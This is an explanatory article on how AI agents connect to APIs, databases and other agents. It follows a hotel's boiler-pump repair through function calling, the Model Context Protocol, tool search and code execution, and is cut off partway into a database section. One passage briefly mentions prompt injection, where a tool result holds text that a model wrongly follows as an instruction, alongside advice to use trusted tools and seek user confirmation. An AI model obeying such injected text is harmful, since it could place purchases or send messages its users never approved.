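# How AI agents connect to APIs, databases and other agents to carry out multi-step tasks

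## What an agent is and how it calls an outside system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Most of the actions are requests to other software, such as a search in a company's records, a query to a supplier's ordering system, a payment, or a job for an agent that another firm runs. Since 2023, AI companies have offered developers a standard way for a model to make such requests. Shared protocols, which began to appear in late 2024, are meant to replace the separate connections that developers used to write for each outside system.

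A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context window limits how many it can take into account at one time. By itself, a language model can only produce text. It cannot look up today's prices or a hotel's maintenance records, and if it writes that it has sent an email, no email goes out. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, likewise explains that a model can describe an action that changes something in the world but needs a tool to carry it out.

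A tool here is an outside function that the model can request. Many tools are a thin layer over an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. A supplier's API, for example, might accept a part number and return the quantity in stock. Other tools reach a database, an organised store of records that programs read and change through queries. Both sides of any such exchange must follow the same protocol, a set of rules for the form and order of messages. Browsers and websites, for instance, use a protocol called HTTP.

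Interoperability is the ability of two systems from different makers to exchange information and use it. *Explaining interoperability* (Rijo, 2026) cites a 1990 dictionary from the engineers' association IEEE for the term. Using the information is harder than exchanging it. If a supplier's system returns the number 3, the hotel has received information, but it can't use it until its own software interprets the 3 as three pumps in a warehouse rather than a three-week delay.

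### The boiler pump

Suppose the pump in a hotel's boiler breaks, and the manager types a single instruction to the hotel's agent: get the pump replaced, pay at most 400 euros for the part, and confirm tomorrow that everything is in order. The instruction doesn't identify the pump, so the agent has to look up the model in the hotel's database. It also has to check several suppliers' stock, arrange a visit with a repair firm whose own agent handles bookings, and then buy the part. The next day, it has to return to the job and confirm that everything is in order.

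No single company controls all of these systems, and the steps depend on each other. If the model number is wrong at the start, every later step will be wrong too, however well the agent performs it. If the agent orders the pump before the repair firm has agreed to a date, the pump may sit unused for a week.

### One tool call, step by step

Consider one small piece of this, the question to a single supplier about stock. Before the pump ever broke, a developer wrote a description of the tool. It has a name, a few words of plain language, and a JSON schema. JSON is a text format for data in which each value stands next to a label. A JSON schema is itself a piece of JSON, and it lists the inputs that a request may contain, the type of each one (text, whole number, true or false) and the ones that a request must not omit. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for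 developers, the stock check could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "check_stock",
  "description": "Returns units in stock, price in euros and dispatch time for one spare part.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "part_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Manufacturer's number for the part, not for the boiler"
      },
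      "quantity": { "type": "integer" },
      "delivery": { "type": "string", "enum": ["standard", "next_day"] }
    },
    "required": ["part_number", "quantity", "delivery"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The word "enum" introduces a closed list: for delivery, the model may write one of two values and no others.

The agent's program first sends the model the manager's instruction and a text description of every available tool. OpenAI places these descriptions in the system message, the block of standing instructions before the conversation, so they take up room in the context window and the developer pays for them like any other input. The model never receives the code behind a tool, so OpenAI suggests an "intern test" in which developers ask whether a human intern could use the function correctly given only the description.

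The model then produces a request, known as a tool call, instead of an answer. The request contains the tool's name, `check_stock`, and its inputs, for instance `{"part_number": "P-2560", "quantity": 1, "delivery": "next_day"}`. At this point the tool call is only text. Anthropic writes that "The model never runs anything on its own."

The surrounding program then reads the request, checks it, adds the hotel's login for the supplier, sends the message over the network and waits. (For a few general tools, such as web search, the AI company can run the code on its own servers, without involving the developer's program.) When the supplier's reply arrives, the program turns it into text and attaches the identifier of the request, because a model may make several calls at once and each result must be matched to its call. OpenAI lets the developer choose the form of the result, which can be JSON,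 an error code or an ordinary sentence, since the model has to interpret the text in any case.

The program now sends the original instruction, the model's request and the result back to the model. The model uses the stock figure to choose its next step, which may be to ask a second supplier, turn to the repair firm, or write its final answer to the manager. In code, this is a short loop that continues as long as the model's response ends in a tool call. Any other ending stops the loop. The program then has to check why the response ended, because the model may have finished the task, reached its output limit or refused to continue.

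Each request to the model includes the earlier exchange, so the total amount of text to process grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose the instruction and tool descriptions take *D* tokens, and each call with its result adds *r*. A task with *n* calls needs *n* + 1 requests, which together contain (*n* + 1)*D* + *rn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With *D* = 2,000, *r* = 500 and ten calls, the total is 49,500 tokens, although the finished conversation is only 7,000 tokens long. Caching, which lets an AI company reuse its earlier work on repeated text, lowers the bill, but a long task with bulky results still costs much more than one would expect from its number of steps.

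### Where the code ends and the judgement begins

The loop, the check against the schema, the login and the network request are ordinary code. Developers can test them, and the same input produces the same behaviour every time. The rest depends on the model's judgement: whether to call a tool, which one to call, what inputs to give it, what the result means, and whether the job is done.

Failures in the code, such as a slow response from the supplier's server or an expired password, usually return an error that the model can read and respond to. Failures of judgement are harder to detect because they tend to produce a valid request and a plausible answer.

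The model can pick the wrong tool, and the risk grows with the number of tools that sound alike. OpenAI advises developers, as a soft rule, to offer fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn and let the model search for the rest. Sometimes the right tool does not exist. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares agents that call ready-made tools with agents that type commands and agents that use websites, on the same office tasks. The agents with ready-made tools used the fewest tokens in most categories. In two exceptions, no available tool returned the information the task asked for, and the agents used large numbers of tokens on calls that could not answer the question. They averaged 391,000 tokens per task for searches in one company knowledge base and 142,000 for reading and listing items on GitLab, a platform for software projects.

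The model can also choose the right tool but fill in a wrong argument. OpenAI's strict mode, set in the last line of the schema above, forces each call to fit the schema, which prevents missing or invented fields but not wrong values. For example, `check_stock` will accept the boiler's model number in place of the pump's, because both are strings. OpenAI recommends having the code supply any value it already knows, instead of asking the model for it. In its example, a refund function has no field for the order number because the code supplies it from an earlier step. The hotel's delivery address and the 400-euro limit also belong in code. If the code compares the price with the limit just before the purchase, the limit holds even when the model fails to follow the manager's instruction.

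Misread results are the hardest errors to catch. Suppose the supplier's reply gives three units in stock and a dispatch time of nine working days. A model that reads the first figure but overlooks the second will report that the pump is available and book the repair for tomorrow. The exchange is correctly formed, so no check rejects it, and the mistake is discovered when the fitter arrives and there is no pump. A result can even contain text that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. When OpenAI introduced function calling in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), it pointed to a demonstration of this and advised developers to rely on trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before an agent sends an email or makes a purchase.

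### Earlier languages for agents

Researchers wanted programs to negotiate with each other long before language models could write a usable request. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) begins its timeline in 1993 with KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A KQML message labeled its content with the receiver, the language of the content, and a verb such as "ask-if", "tell" or "reply" that specified what kind of act the message was. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which dates from 1996, went further with its Agent Communication Language, FIPA ACL, which defined each kind of message by formal conditions on the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. For example, an agent had to believe something before it could inform another agent of it.

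Neither language spread across the open web. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the complexity of the FIPA standards and their poor fit with the web, which is better suited to simple requests that do not depend on a long shared dialogue. The Agentcities experiment showed that even agents that complied with the standard needed further agreements outside it before they could work together. A second attempt, the Semantic Web of the early 2000s, put the meaning into the data by labelling it with terms from formal vocabularies that any program could look up. It stalled largely because of the cost of labelling.

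According to Petrova and colleagues, agents now rely on the model to interpret meaning. Tool descriptions use a sentence of plain English where earlier designers wanted a shared formal vocabulary. This takes far less work and explains why the newer protocols can be so simple. But a formal vocabulary fixed what a term meant when both sides kept to it. The model has to interpret a plain description, and it can end up putting a boiler's number in the field for a pump's.

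The research project ReAct had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions, with the result of each action informing the next piece of reasoning. Another project, Toolformer, from 2023, trained a model to decide when and how to insert API calls into the text it was generating. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that were further trained to detect when a request needed a function and to write JSON that matched the function's description. A request to email Anya about coffee next Friday would become a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body, and a question about last month's orders could become a database query. In a blog post that day, *Function calling and other API updates*, the programmer Simon Willison described the feature as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The feature mainly improved reliability, since developers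 no longer had to extract the model's intended action from ordinary prose.

### A hundred connectors or twenty-five

Function calling settled how a model requests a tool, but not who builds the connection to it. Ehtesham and colleagues note that each agent framework had its own conventions for describing tools and handling logins and permissions, so a tool written for one framework needed an adapter to work in another.

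If 5 applications each have to reach 20 services and every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write and maintain 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. If all the applications and services adopt one protocol, each implements it once, which makes 5 + 20 = 25 implementations. Adding another service then takes one more implementation instead of five more connectors. The saving depends on scale. A single application with 20 services needs 20 connectors without a shared protocol and 21 implementations with one, so a hotel with one agent has little reason to invent a protocol, though it has good reason to use one that its suppliers already support. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, applies this idea to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), from April 2025, applies it to agents that hand work to each other.

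The figure of 25 doesn't account for differences in the content of the messages. Two suppliers can follow the same protocol exactly while one labels its stock figure `available` and the other `qty`, or one quotes prices with tax and the other without. The model has to reconcile these differences each time it reads a reply.

### Using the API or using the website

An agent can also operate the website that a supplier has built for human customers instead of calling an API. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, a 2025 comparison, distinguishes agents that call APIs from agents that use a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and forms on a screen. A small parts dealer may have a web shop but no API, and an agent can use the shop without any extra work by the dealer.

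Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared ways of connecting agents to online shops. They built four test shops with a total of 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, from finding every offer for a named processor to completing a checkout. One agent clicked links and filled in forms on the shops' web pages. Another called the shops' APIs through MCP, with function names and result formats that differed between shops, much as they would between real suppliers. The researchers ran each agent with four models from 2025. For the search tasks, they computed an F1 score, which combines the share of returned products that were correct with the share of correct products that the agent found. A perfect score is 1.

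| Average over four models | Web pages | APIs through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed exactly | 57% | 62% |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Tokens per task | 241,136 | 139,569 |
| Cost per task | $0.52 | $0.27 |
| Time per task | 291 s | 62 s |

The API agent took about a fifth of the time the web-page agent did and cost about half as much. Its lead in accuracy was smaller and came almost entirely from well-specified tasks. On searches for a specific product, the API agent had an F1 score of 0.90 and the web-page agent 0.77. On filling carts and checking out, the scores were 0.92 and 0.77. On vague requests, such as finding a compatible part, the web-page agent scored slightly higher, at 0.63 to 0.59. For the hotel, this means an API would help much more when the agent has the pump's part number than when it has to find "something that fits this boiler".

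Two details of the set-up complicate the comparison. The MCP servers searched by similarity of meaning, while the web-page agent had to use the shops' own search boxes, so some of the gap may come from the MCP servers' better search. The web-page agent also read the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page like those used by screen-reading software for blind people, rather than screenshots, because screenshots had lowered performance in earlier tests.

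Agents that work from the screen have improved a great deal since then. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested the same model with the same operations through a screen and through an API, on four sets of tasks. The scores were within four points of each other, and the screen was ahead on two of the four sets. Two years earlier, according to the paper, screen agents had lagged far behind. The tasks were very different from shopping, such as steering through three-dimensional scenes and marking objects in video, and the agents used software written for the study, which is easier to work in than a dealer's cluttered web shop. The paper also acknowledges that efficiency may differ between the two routes even where success does not. Some of the accuracy gap may therefore have closed while the fivefold difference in time that Steiner and colleagues found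 remains.

An agent without a screen may do worse because of its tools. In *GUI vs. CLI*, a matched comparison from June 2026, the best screen agent fully passed 59.1% of tasks, while the best command-line agent, which uses typed commands and a set of prepared skills, passed 48.2%. After the researchers filled gaps in the set of skills, the command-line figure rose to 69.3%. That figure is probably generous, because they used the program that checks the results to guide the additions, and developers rarely have that help outside a test. Still, the result is consistent with the fruitless tool calls in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. In both papers, agents with tools can do what their catalogue covers and tend to struggle outside it.

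The type of connection also affects how much an agent can do by mistake. In its report on the 2025 comparison of the two kinds of agent, the news site The Decoder notes that developers can restrict API access function by function, while a screen agent can often use the whole interface. A supplier's API could let the hotel's agent check stock and nothing else, whereas a browser session under the manager's login would also give it access to the saved credit card. Small changes to a page's appearance disrupt screen agents more easily, but a person can watch every step they take, which is harder with calls between programs. For the pump, a sensible developer would use APIs for the suppliers that offer them and a browser for the dealer that has only a web shop, with a person approving the order there.

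## The Model Context Protocol and access to tools and data

So far the hotel's program has sent its stock check directly to a supplier's API, over a connection that a developer wrote just for that supplier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces that custom connection with a standard one. The supplier runs an MCP server, a program that offers the supplier's functions in a form any MCP application can read, so the hotel's agent can use them without a hotel developer having to study the supplier's API. The API usually still exists, and the MCP server translates the agent's requests into calls to it.

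### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, here the hotel's agent program with its model, its logins and its record of the conversation. The host creates a separate client for each server it uses, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. An agent connected to the maintenance database, two suppliers and a calendar therefore runs four clients. A server can run on the same machine as the host and exchange messages through a local program's input and output streams (the "stdio" transport). It can also run on another company's machines, which the client reaches over HTTP.

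This arrangement limits how much a supplier can learn. Under a design principle in the Model Context Protocol documentation, the full conversation stays with the host and no server can see into another. One supplier's server won't receive the manager's 400-euro ceiling or a competitor's quote just because the agent knows them. But the model writes the inputs to each call, so it can still put the ceiling in any free-text field a tool has.

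A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Resources are data for the application to read, such as a file or a database record, and prompts are reusable templates for instructions to a model. A server for the hotel's maintenance database might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that lists the tables and their columns, and a prompt with a few examples of good queries.

The model decides when to call a tool. The specification's page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call, so an application that never asks anyone can still conform to the protocol.

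### The stock check as an MCP exchange

MCP versions are identified by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, an older convention in which each request carries a method name, inputs and an identifier, and the reply repeats the identifier. Under the current version, the stock check takes at most three requests.

The client can begin with `server/discover`. The supplier's server replies with the protocol versions it supports, the kinds of thing it offers and, optionally, some plain-language guidance for the model. Every server has to support this request, but sending it is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) explains that a client can go directly to the request it needs, and if the versions don't match, it gets an error and can try again. The reply can also include the server's name, which nobody verifies, so clients shouldn't base security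 decisions on it.

The client then sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the name, description and input schema of each tool, much like the `check_stock` definition in the last section. The host merges the lists from all its servers and passes the result to the model. Since two suppliers may both call their tool `check_stock`, the host needs a way to distinguish them, such as a prefix on each name.

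The model then writes its tool call exactly as before. It doesn't need to know that MCP is involved. The host hands the call to the right client, which sends this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: parts-supplier.example
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: check_stock
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "check_stock",
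   "arguments": {"part_number": "P-2560", "quantity": 1,
                 "delivery": "next_day"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "hotel-agent", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}
   }}}
```

The `_meta` block in every request identifies the client and lists the protocol version it uses and the optional features it supports. ("Elicitation" means the client can ask the user a question.) The headers at the top repeat the method and the tool's name so that network equipment between the client and server can route or limit requests without reading the body. If the headers and body don't match, the server rejects the request.

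The result comes back under the same identifier:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "{\"units\": 3, \"price_eur\": 386, \"dispatch_working_days\": 9}"}],
   "structuredContent":
     {"units": 3, "price_eur": 386, "dispatch_working_days": 9},
   "isError": false}}
```

The reply gives the same facts twice, as text and as labelled values that a program can check. If a supplier publishes an output schema for those values, the client can reject a reply in which the price is missing, but the schema can't ensure that the model takes the nine working days into account.

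MCP separates errors into two types according to whether a model can do anything about them. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which the host may keep from the model. A failure inside the tool comes back as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a text explanation, which the Model Context Protocol specification recommends passing on to the model. The supplier can use this second type to catch the mix-up between the boiler's number and the pump's. If its server recognises the number as a boiler's and returns an error explaining this, the model can look up the right number and repeat the call. If the server finds no match and returns zero units, the model will conclude that the pump is out of stock.

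### Why the sessions went

Under the previous version, 2025-11-25, the client had to send an `initialize` request with its version and capabilities before it could check the stock. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. The opening exchange was compulsory, but the server's developers could choose whether to assign a session (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*).

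Sessions cause little trouble when one program serves one user. But a busy supplier runs several identical copies of its server behind a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming requests across them. Suppose copy A opens the hotel's session and keeps the details in its own memory. If the load balancer sends the next request to copy B, which has no record of the session, copy B can't continue it. With three copies and requests spread at random, about two-thirds of follow-up requests would go to the wrong copy.

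Operators could work around this in two ways. They could have the load balancer send each client back to the same copy ("sticky" routing), which spreads the load unevenly and breaks the session if that copy shuts down. Or they could keep all sessions in a shared store that every copy can access, which is one more system to run. Van Gent and Smith (December 2025) called these connections a bottleneck for companies handling millions of requests a day in *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports*. Google, which helped lead the redesign, reports in *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* that its engineers ran into the same problem when they deployed MCP servers in the cloud.

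The opening exchange also often led to no tool calls. Smith (2026) reported in *Connecting Context* that only about 1% of the traffic to a public MCP server run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, consisted of tool calls. About 2% of the opened sessions went on to more than one call. These figures come from a single, unusual server that many developers connect to just to try it, but they suggest that sessions had little benefit there, since a session helps only from the second request onwards.

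The 2026-07-28 version drops both the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer, and the load balancer can hand out requests in turn. This makes every request a little longer. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client whose connection breaks also can no longer resume the reply and has to send the request again under a new identifier. This is harmless for a stock check, but a repeated order might buy a second pump unless the supplier's server recognises the duplicate.

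### Baskets and other handles

Some work does need memory between calls. If the hotel's agent puts a pump and then a set of seals into a shopping basket, the supplier's server has to know that both belong together. Without sessions, it does this with an explicit handle. The agent calls `create_basket`, and the result contains an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The server stores the basket under that identifier, and the model copies it into each later call:

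```json
{"name": "add_item",
 "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3", "sku": "P-2560"}}
```

The protocol has no special field for a handle, which is ordinary text in one result and an ordinary input to the next call. The maintainers argue in their release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), that handles work better than a hidden session because the model can read a handle and pass it from one tool to another. For example, an agent could hold open baskets at two suppliers, compare the totals including delivery, and check out only one.

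The maintainers give no measurements to support this claim, and the design moves some work from code to the model. A session identifier travelled in a header that the model never touched, whereas a basket identifier is part of the conversation. A model working with two baskets can therefore add the seals to the wrong one, and a host that shortens a long conversation can delete the identifier.

The server's developers also take on duties that the session used to cover. In *MCP in production*, Kearns (2026) says each handle needs an owner, a lifetime and a way of being cleaned up, since nothing expires by itself when a client disconnects. Above all, the server has to check on every call that the basket belongs to the account making the request, so that nobody can use a basket just by knowing its identifier. The specification suggests stating the lifetime in the tool's description ("baskets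 expire after 24 hours of inactivity") so that the model can account for it, and returning a plain error for an expired basket so that the model can start a new one.

### When the server needs an answer

Some tools need further input from the user to finish, such as a missing address or a confirmation. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes how, before the redesign, the server sent its question to the client while the original call stayed open. That again tied the call to one copy of the server. The current method splits the conversation into separate requests that any copy can handle.

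Say the agent calls `place_order` for the basket. The supplier's server doesn't place the order yet. It returns a result whose type is `input_required` in place of `complete`:

```json
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {
   "confirm": {
     "method": "elicitation/create",
     "params": {
       "mode": "form",
       "message": "Order 1 pump P-2560 for 386 euros?",
       "requestedSchema": {
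         "type": "object",
         "properties": {"agree": {"type": "boolean"}},
         "required": ["agree"]}}}},
 "requestState": "eyJiYXNrZXQiOi..."}
```

The host shows the manager the question. When the manager answers, the client resends the original `place_order` call with a new identifier, the answer, and the unchanged `requestState` text. The server wrote that text to record how far the order had got, so another copy of the server can continue from there even if it has never handled a request from the hotel. If the manager doesn't answer, the client sends nothing more and the order never goes through.

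Because the note passes through the client, a dishonest client could alter it, for instance to lower the price. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to protect the note with a cryptographic check wherever a change could do damage. It also recommends that the note include the account, a short expiry time and the details of the original request. A client could still submit a valid note twice before it expires, so for anything that must happen only once, the server has to record which notes it has already accepted.

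The rules also let the client collect the answer "from the user or other sources". A supplier that receives `"agree": true` knows that the hotel's software confirmed the order, but can't tell from the message whether a person did. How far the supplier can rely on the confirmation depends on the host's policy on who may answer.

For slower jobs, such as a refund that takes a minute to process, an optional extension called Tasks lets the server return a reference that the client can check later.

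### Cached lists and retired features

The list of tools rarely changes, so a client that requests it before every job wastes time. Lists now include two fields, `ttlMs`, which sets how many milliseconds the client may treat the list as current, and `cacheScope`, which determines whether different users may share one stored copy. A `ttlMs` of 300,000 lets the client reuse the list for five minutes. A client that subscribes to change notices discards its copy as soon as one arrives, even if the five minutes aren't up. Server developers have to set these values themselves to get any benefit. In the official Python library, the defaults are zero milliseconds and no sharing, according to its page on *Caching hints*.

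Developers need to choose the scope carefully because a server may offer more tools to users with more permissions. If they mark a manager's tool list as shareable, an intermediary could give it to a receptionist. She still couldn't use the extra tools if the server checks permissions on each call, but her agent would waste effort trying to.

The new version also deprecates several features, which will still work for at least twelve months but shouldn't be adopted in new software. Roots lets a client specify to a server which folders are relevant to its work; servers should now receive folders as ordinary tool inputs or in their configuration. Sampling lets a server use the host's language model; a server that needs a model should now call an AI company's API directly. Logging sends diagnostic messages to the client, a job that general-purpose monitoring tools already do. Older methods of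 carrying messages over HTTP and registering clients for login are also deprecated.

The maintainers say they don't intend to make another breaking change like the move away from sessions. They have since committed to two versions a year, on the last Tuesdays of March and September, in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), published on 11 November. Proposals that aren't finished in time will wait for the next version. The first version on this schedule is due on 30 March 2027, replacing an earlier target of December 2026.

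### What a large catalogue costs

A shared protocol makes it easy to connect a server, so developers connect many. Each one adds its descriptions to the text that the model has to process. If the hotel's agent uses 5 servers with 30 tools each, and a description averages 250 tokens, the catalogue takes up

5 × 30 × 250 = 37,500 tokens

before the model has read the manager's instruction. The host also sends it again with every request to the model. A task with ten tool calls takes eleven requests, so the descriptions alone account for 412,500 tokens of input. Caching makes the repeats cheaper, but they occupy the context window all the same.

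Real catalogues vary widely around that average. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gave the example of five servers whose 58 tools needed about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 per tool. The 11 tools for the messaging service Slack took about 21,000 of those tokens. The largest set of definitions that Anthropic had seen internally took 134,000 tokens. By contrast, Kearns cites measurements by the software platform GitHub, where a server with 40 tools added 10 to 15 kilobytes of text per request, or under 100 tokens per tool at roughly four characters per token. The number of tokens per tool evidently depends a great deal on how developers write the descriptions and which tools they switch on.

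Surplus tools can also lead the model to make needless calls. In one run of a GitHub workflow that only had to scan changes in local files, the agent called a repository search tool 342 times, 58% of all its calls, although the job did not need it. Removing unused tools is the simplest remedy for an agent with a fixed job. GitHub found that doing so cut each request by 8 to 12 kilobytes without changing the agents' behaviour.

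Shortening the remaining descriptions is riskier. In Anthropic's internal tests, lengthening tool definitions with sample calls raised accuracy on tools with complicated inputs from 72% to 90%.

### Searching for tools on demand

An agent with a broad job can't discard tools in advance, because any of them might be needed later, but it can leave them out of the context window until it needs them. The host still collects the full catalogue from its servers, but the model initially receives only a search tool. If a pump breaks, for example, the model might search for "spare part stock". The search returns a few matching tools, and the host adds their full descriptions to the conversation.

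For the hotel, a search tool of 500 tokens and five retrieved descriptions of 250 would come to 1,750 tokens, under a twentieth of the original 37,500. Anthropic's own example, with more than 50 tools, went from about 77,000 tokens to about 8,700 before any work began. (Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, though the two totals imply nearly 89%.) Accuracy improved as well on its tests with large catalogues:

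| Model | All tools loaded | With tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |

The newer model gained 8.6 points, compared with 25 for the older one. Better models seem to be better at choosing from many tools, so today's models may gain even less accuracy, but the token savings don't depend on the model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a feature it sells.

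Searching for tools adds a step and can miss the right one. If the supplier describes its tool as "query article availability", a keyword search for "spare part stock" won't find it. Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices*, the current advice to host developers, describes alternatives that match by meaning or have a small, cheap model pick the tools. It suggests loading every tool as long as the descriptions stay below a threshold such as 1% to 5% of the context window. The hotel's 37,500 tokens would fill almost 19% of a 200,000-token window but under 4% of a one-million-token window, so whether the same catalogue needs search can depend on the model.

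AI companies charge less for prompt text they have already processed, but they can reuse that work only up to the point where the new prompt first differs from the previous one. Tool descriptions normally come near the start, so if a host adds or removes them there during a conversation, the model must process everything after the change again. This can cost more than removing the descriptions saves, so the advice is to append new descriptions at the end.

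### Letting the model write code

Tool search shortens the descriptions but does nothing about results. If the agent checks twelve suppliers one by one, twelve replies enter the conversation and stay there. The alternative is for the host to present the tools as functions in a programming language and let the model write a short program:

```python
offers = []
for supplier in suppliers:
    reply = supplier.check_stock(
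        part_number="P-2560", quantity=1, delivery="next_day")
    if reply["units"] >= 1 and reply["price_eur"] <= 400:
        offers.append((reply["dispatch_working_days"],
                       reply["price_eur"], supplier.name))
print(sorted(offers)[:3])
```

The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access of its own. Each time the program calls `check_stock`, the host intercepts the call, adds the login, and sends the usual `tools/call` message to the supplier. The replies return to the program, and the model receives only the last line's output, which lists the three quickest offers.

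In November 2025, Anthropic published two very different figures for the tokens this approach saves. *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that loads only the tool files it needs and uses code to move data, such as a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a sales database. This can cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or 98.7%. The post on advanced tool use reports an average reduction of 37% on complex research tasks, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens. The larger figure comes from a case where nearly all the tokens were avoidable. The average is the better guide for planning, because in research the model has to read much of what it retrieves. Accuracy rose by only a few points, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public benchmark.

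Code works well for the loop over suppliers because the comparison is the same each time, but it works badly when replies are less uniform. The program above assumes that every supplier labels its stock figure `units`. If a supplier uses `available` instead, the program will stop with an error, which the model can see and fix. But if a supplier quotes 390 euros before tax, the price will pass the 400-euro check even though the item costs more than 400 with tax, and the model will never read the reply containing the words "excluding VAT". Output schemas help with the labels, but suppliers don't have to provide them.

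Developers also have to build the sandbox, cap its time and memory, and monitor it. MCP's advice is that the host should check each call as it happens, even when the program has been approved, so that permission to compare prices doesn't also allow it to place an order. If a program fails halfway through, the calls it has already made aren't undone, so the model has to work out which ones went through before it tries again.

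The maintainers are working on a more direct way to transfer files. Under a draft extension from November 2026, the client would put the file's name, type and size in the tool call and then send the file itself straight to its destination, so the model wouldn't have to handle it. An agent could then store a 40-megabyte inspection report without any of its contents entering the conversation. The maintainers expect to finish the extension before the end of the year.

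### How many people use it

When the maintainers released the new version on 28 July 2026, they estimated that the main MCP development kits, which provide ready-made code for building clients and servers, were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The kits for the programming languages Python and TypeScript had each passed a billion downloads in total. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the monthly figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. It also reported more than 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's Claude applications, which millions of people use every day.

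Downloads measure activity among developers more than use by agents. Automated systems fetch the same package again each time they test software, so one project can account for thousands of downloads. Counts of tool calls are scarcer and smaller. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless*, a report on a conference talk earlier in 2026, mentions over 20 million calls in a month through Google's open-source MCP software for databases. Honeycomb, a company that sells software monitoring, said in July that agents made nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month. Calls are also an imperfect measure, because some are pointless, as GitHub's 342 searches were.

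### The case for plain APIs and command lines

Some developers think MCP adds unnecessary overhead. Most services already have an API, and many have a command-line program that models know from their training data, so an agent can use them without loading any descriptions. TechStackups' *MCP is solving the wrong problem* argues that choosing and filling in tool calls during a live task is what language models do worst. It recommends having models write API-calling code for a developer to review before it runs, and using MCP only to look up documentation. If a lookup returns a slightly wrong answer, the reviewer can catch the resulting error in the code, whereas a wrong call to a live database takes effect at once.

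The cost objection applies more to the way many hosts used MCP than to the protocol itself. Tool search removes most of the overhead of tool descriptions, and code execution makes MCP tools about as efficient as a script that calls an API. Command lines don't reliably use fewer tokens than MCP either, as *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* showed.

MCP also keeps login credentials away from the code that the model writes. An agent at a command line usually has the same access as its user account. In MCP's version of code execution, the host holds the credentials and can refuse individual calls. A developer can build the same protection around an ordinary API, but must do so separately for each service.

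The point about review is harder to answer. Nobody reads a program that an agent writes and runs within seconds, whether it calls MCP tools or plain APIs, and checking each call as it happens only helps against actions that someone thought to restrict. It would be sensible for the hotel to reach its own database through a small script that a developer has tested, since the hotel controls both ends and the queries hardly change. But the hotel doesn't know in advance which supplier will have the next pump, and a developer can't write and review a script for a dealer that the agent finds on the day the boiler fails.

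## Reading and changing databases

The hotel's agent needs the part number from the hotel's maintenance database before it can order a pump. A relational database, the most common kind, stores records in tables, with a row for each record and a column for each kind of fact. Its schema lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. Programs read and change the records using SQL, a language in which a programmer describes the rows she wants and the database software works out how to find them. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a SQL query.

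### Looking up the pump

Suppose the owner has two hotels, the Harbour and the Station, and one database for both. The `machines` table gives each machine's hotel, number and kind. Each hotel numbers its machines from 1, so number 7 is the boiler at the Harbour and a dishwasher at the Station. The `parts` table has a row for every part that a fitter has ever installed, including these three:

| hotel | machine_no | part | part_number | fitted_on | removed_on |
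|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 7 | pump | P-2210 | 2014-03-02 | 2021-10-11 |
| Harbour | 7 | pump | P-2560 | 2021-10-11 | NULL |
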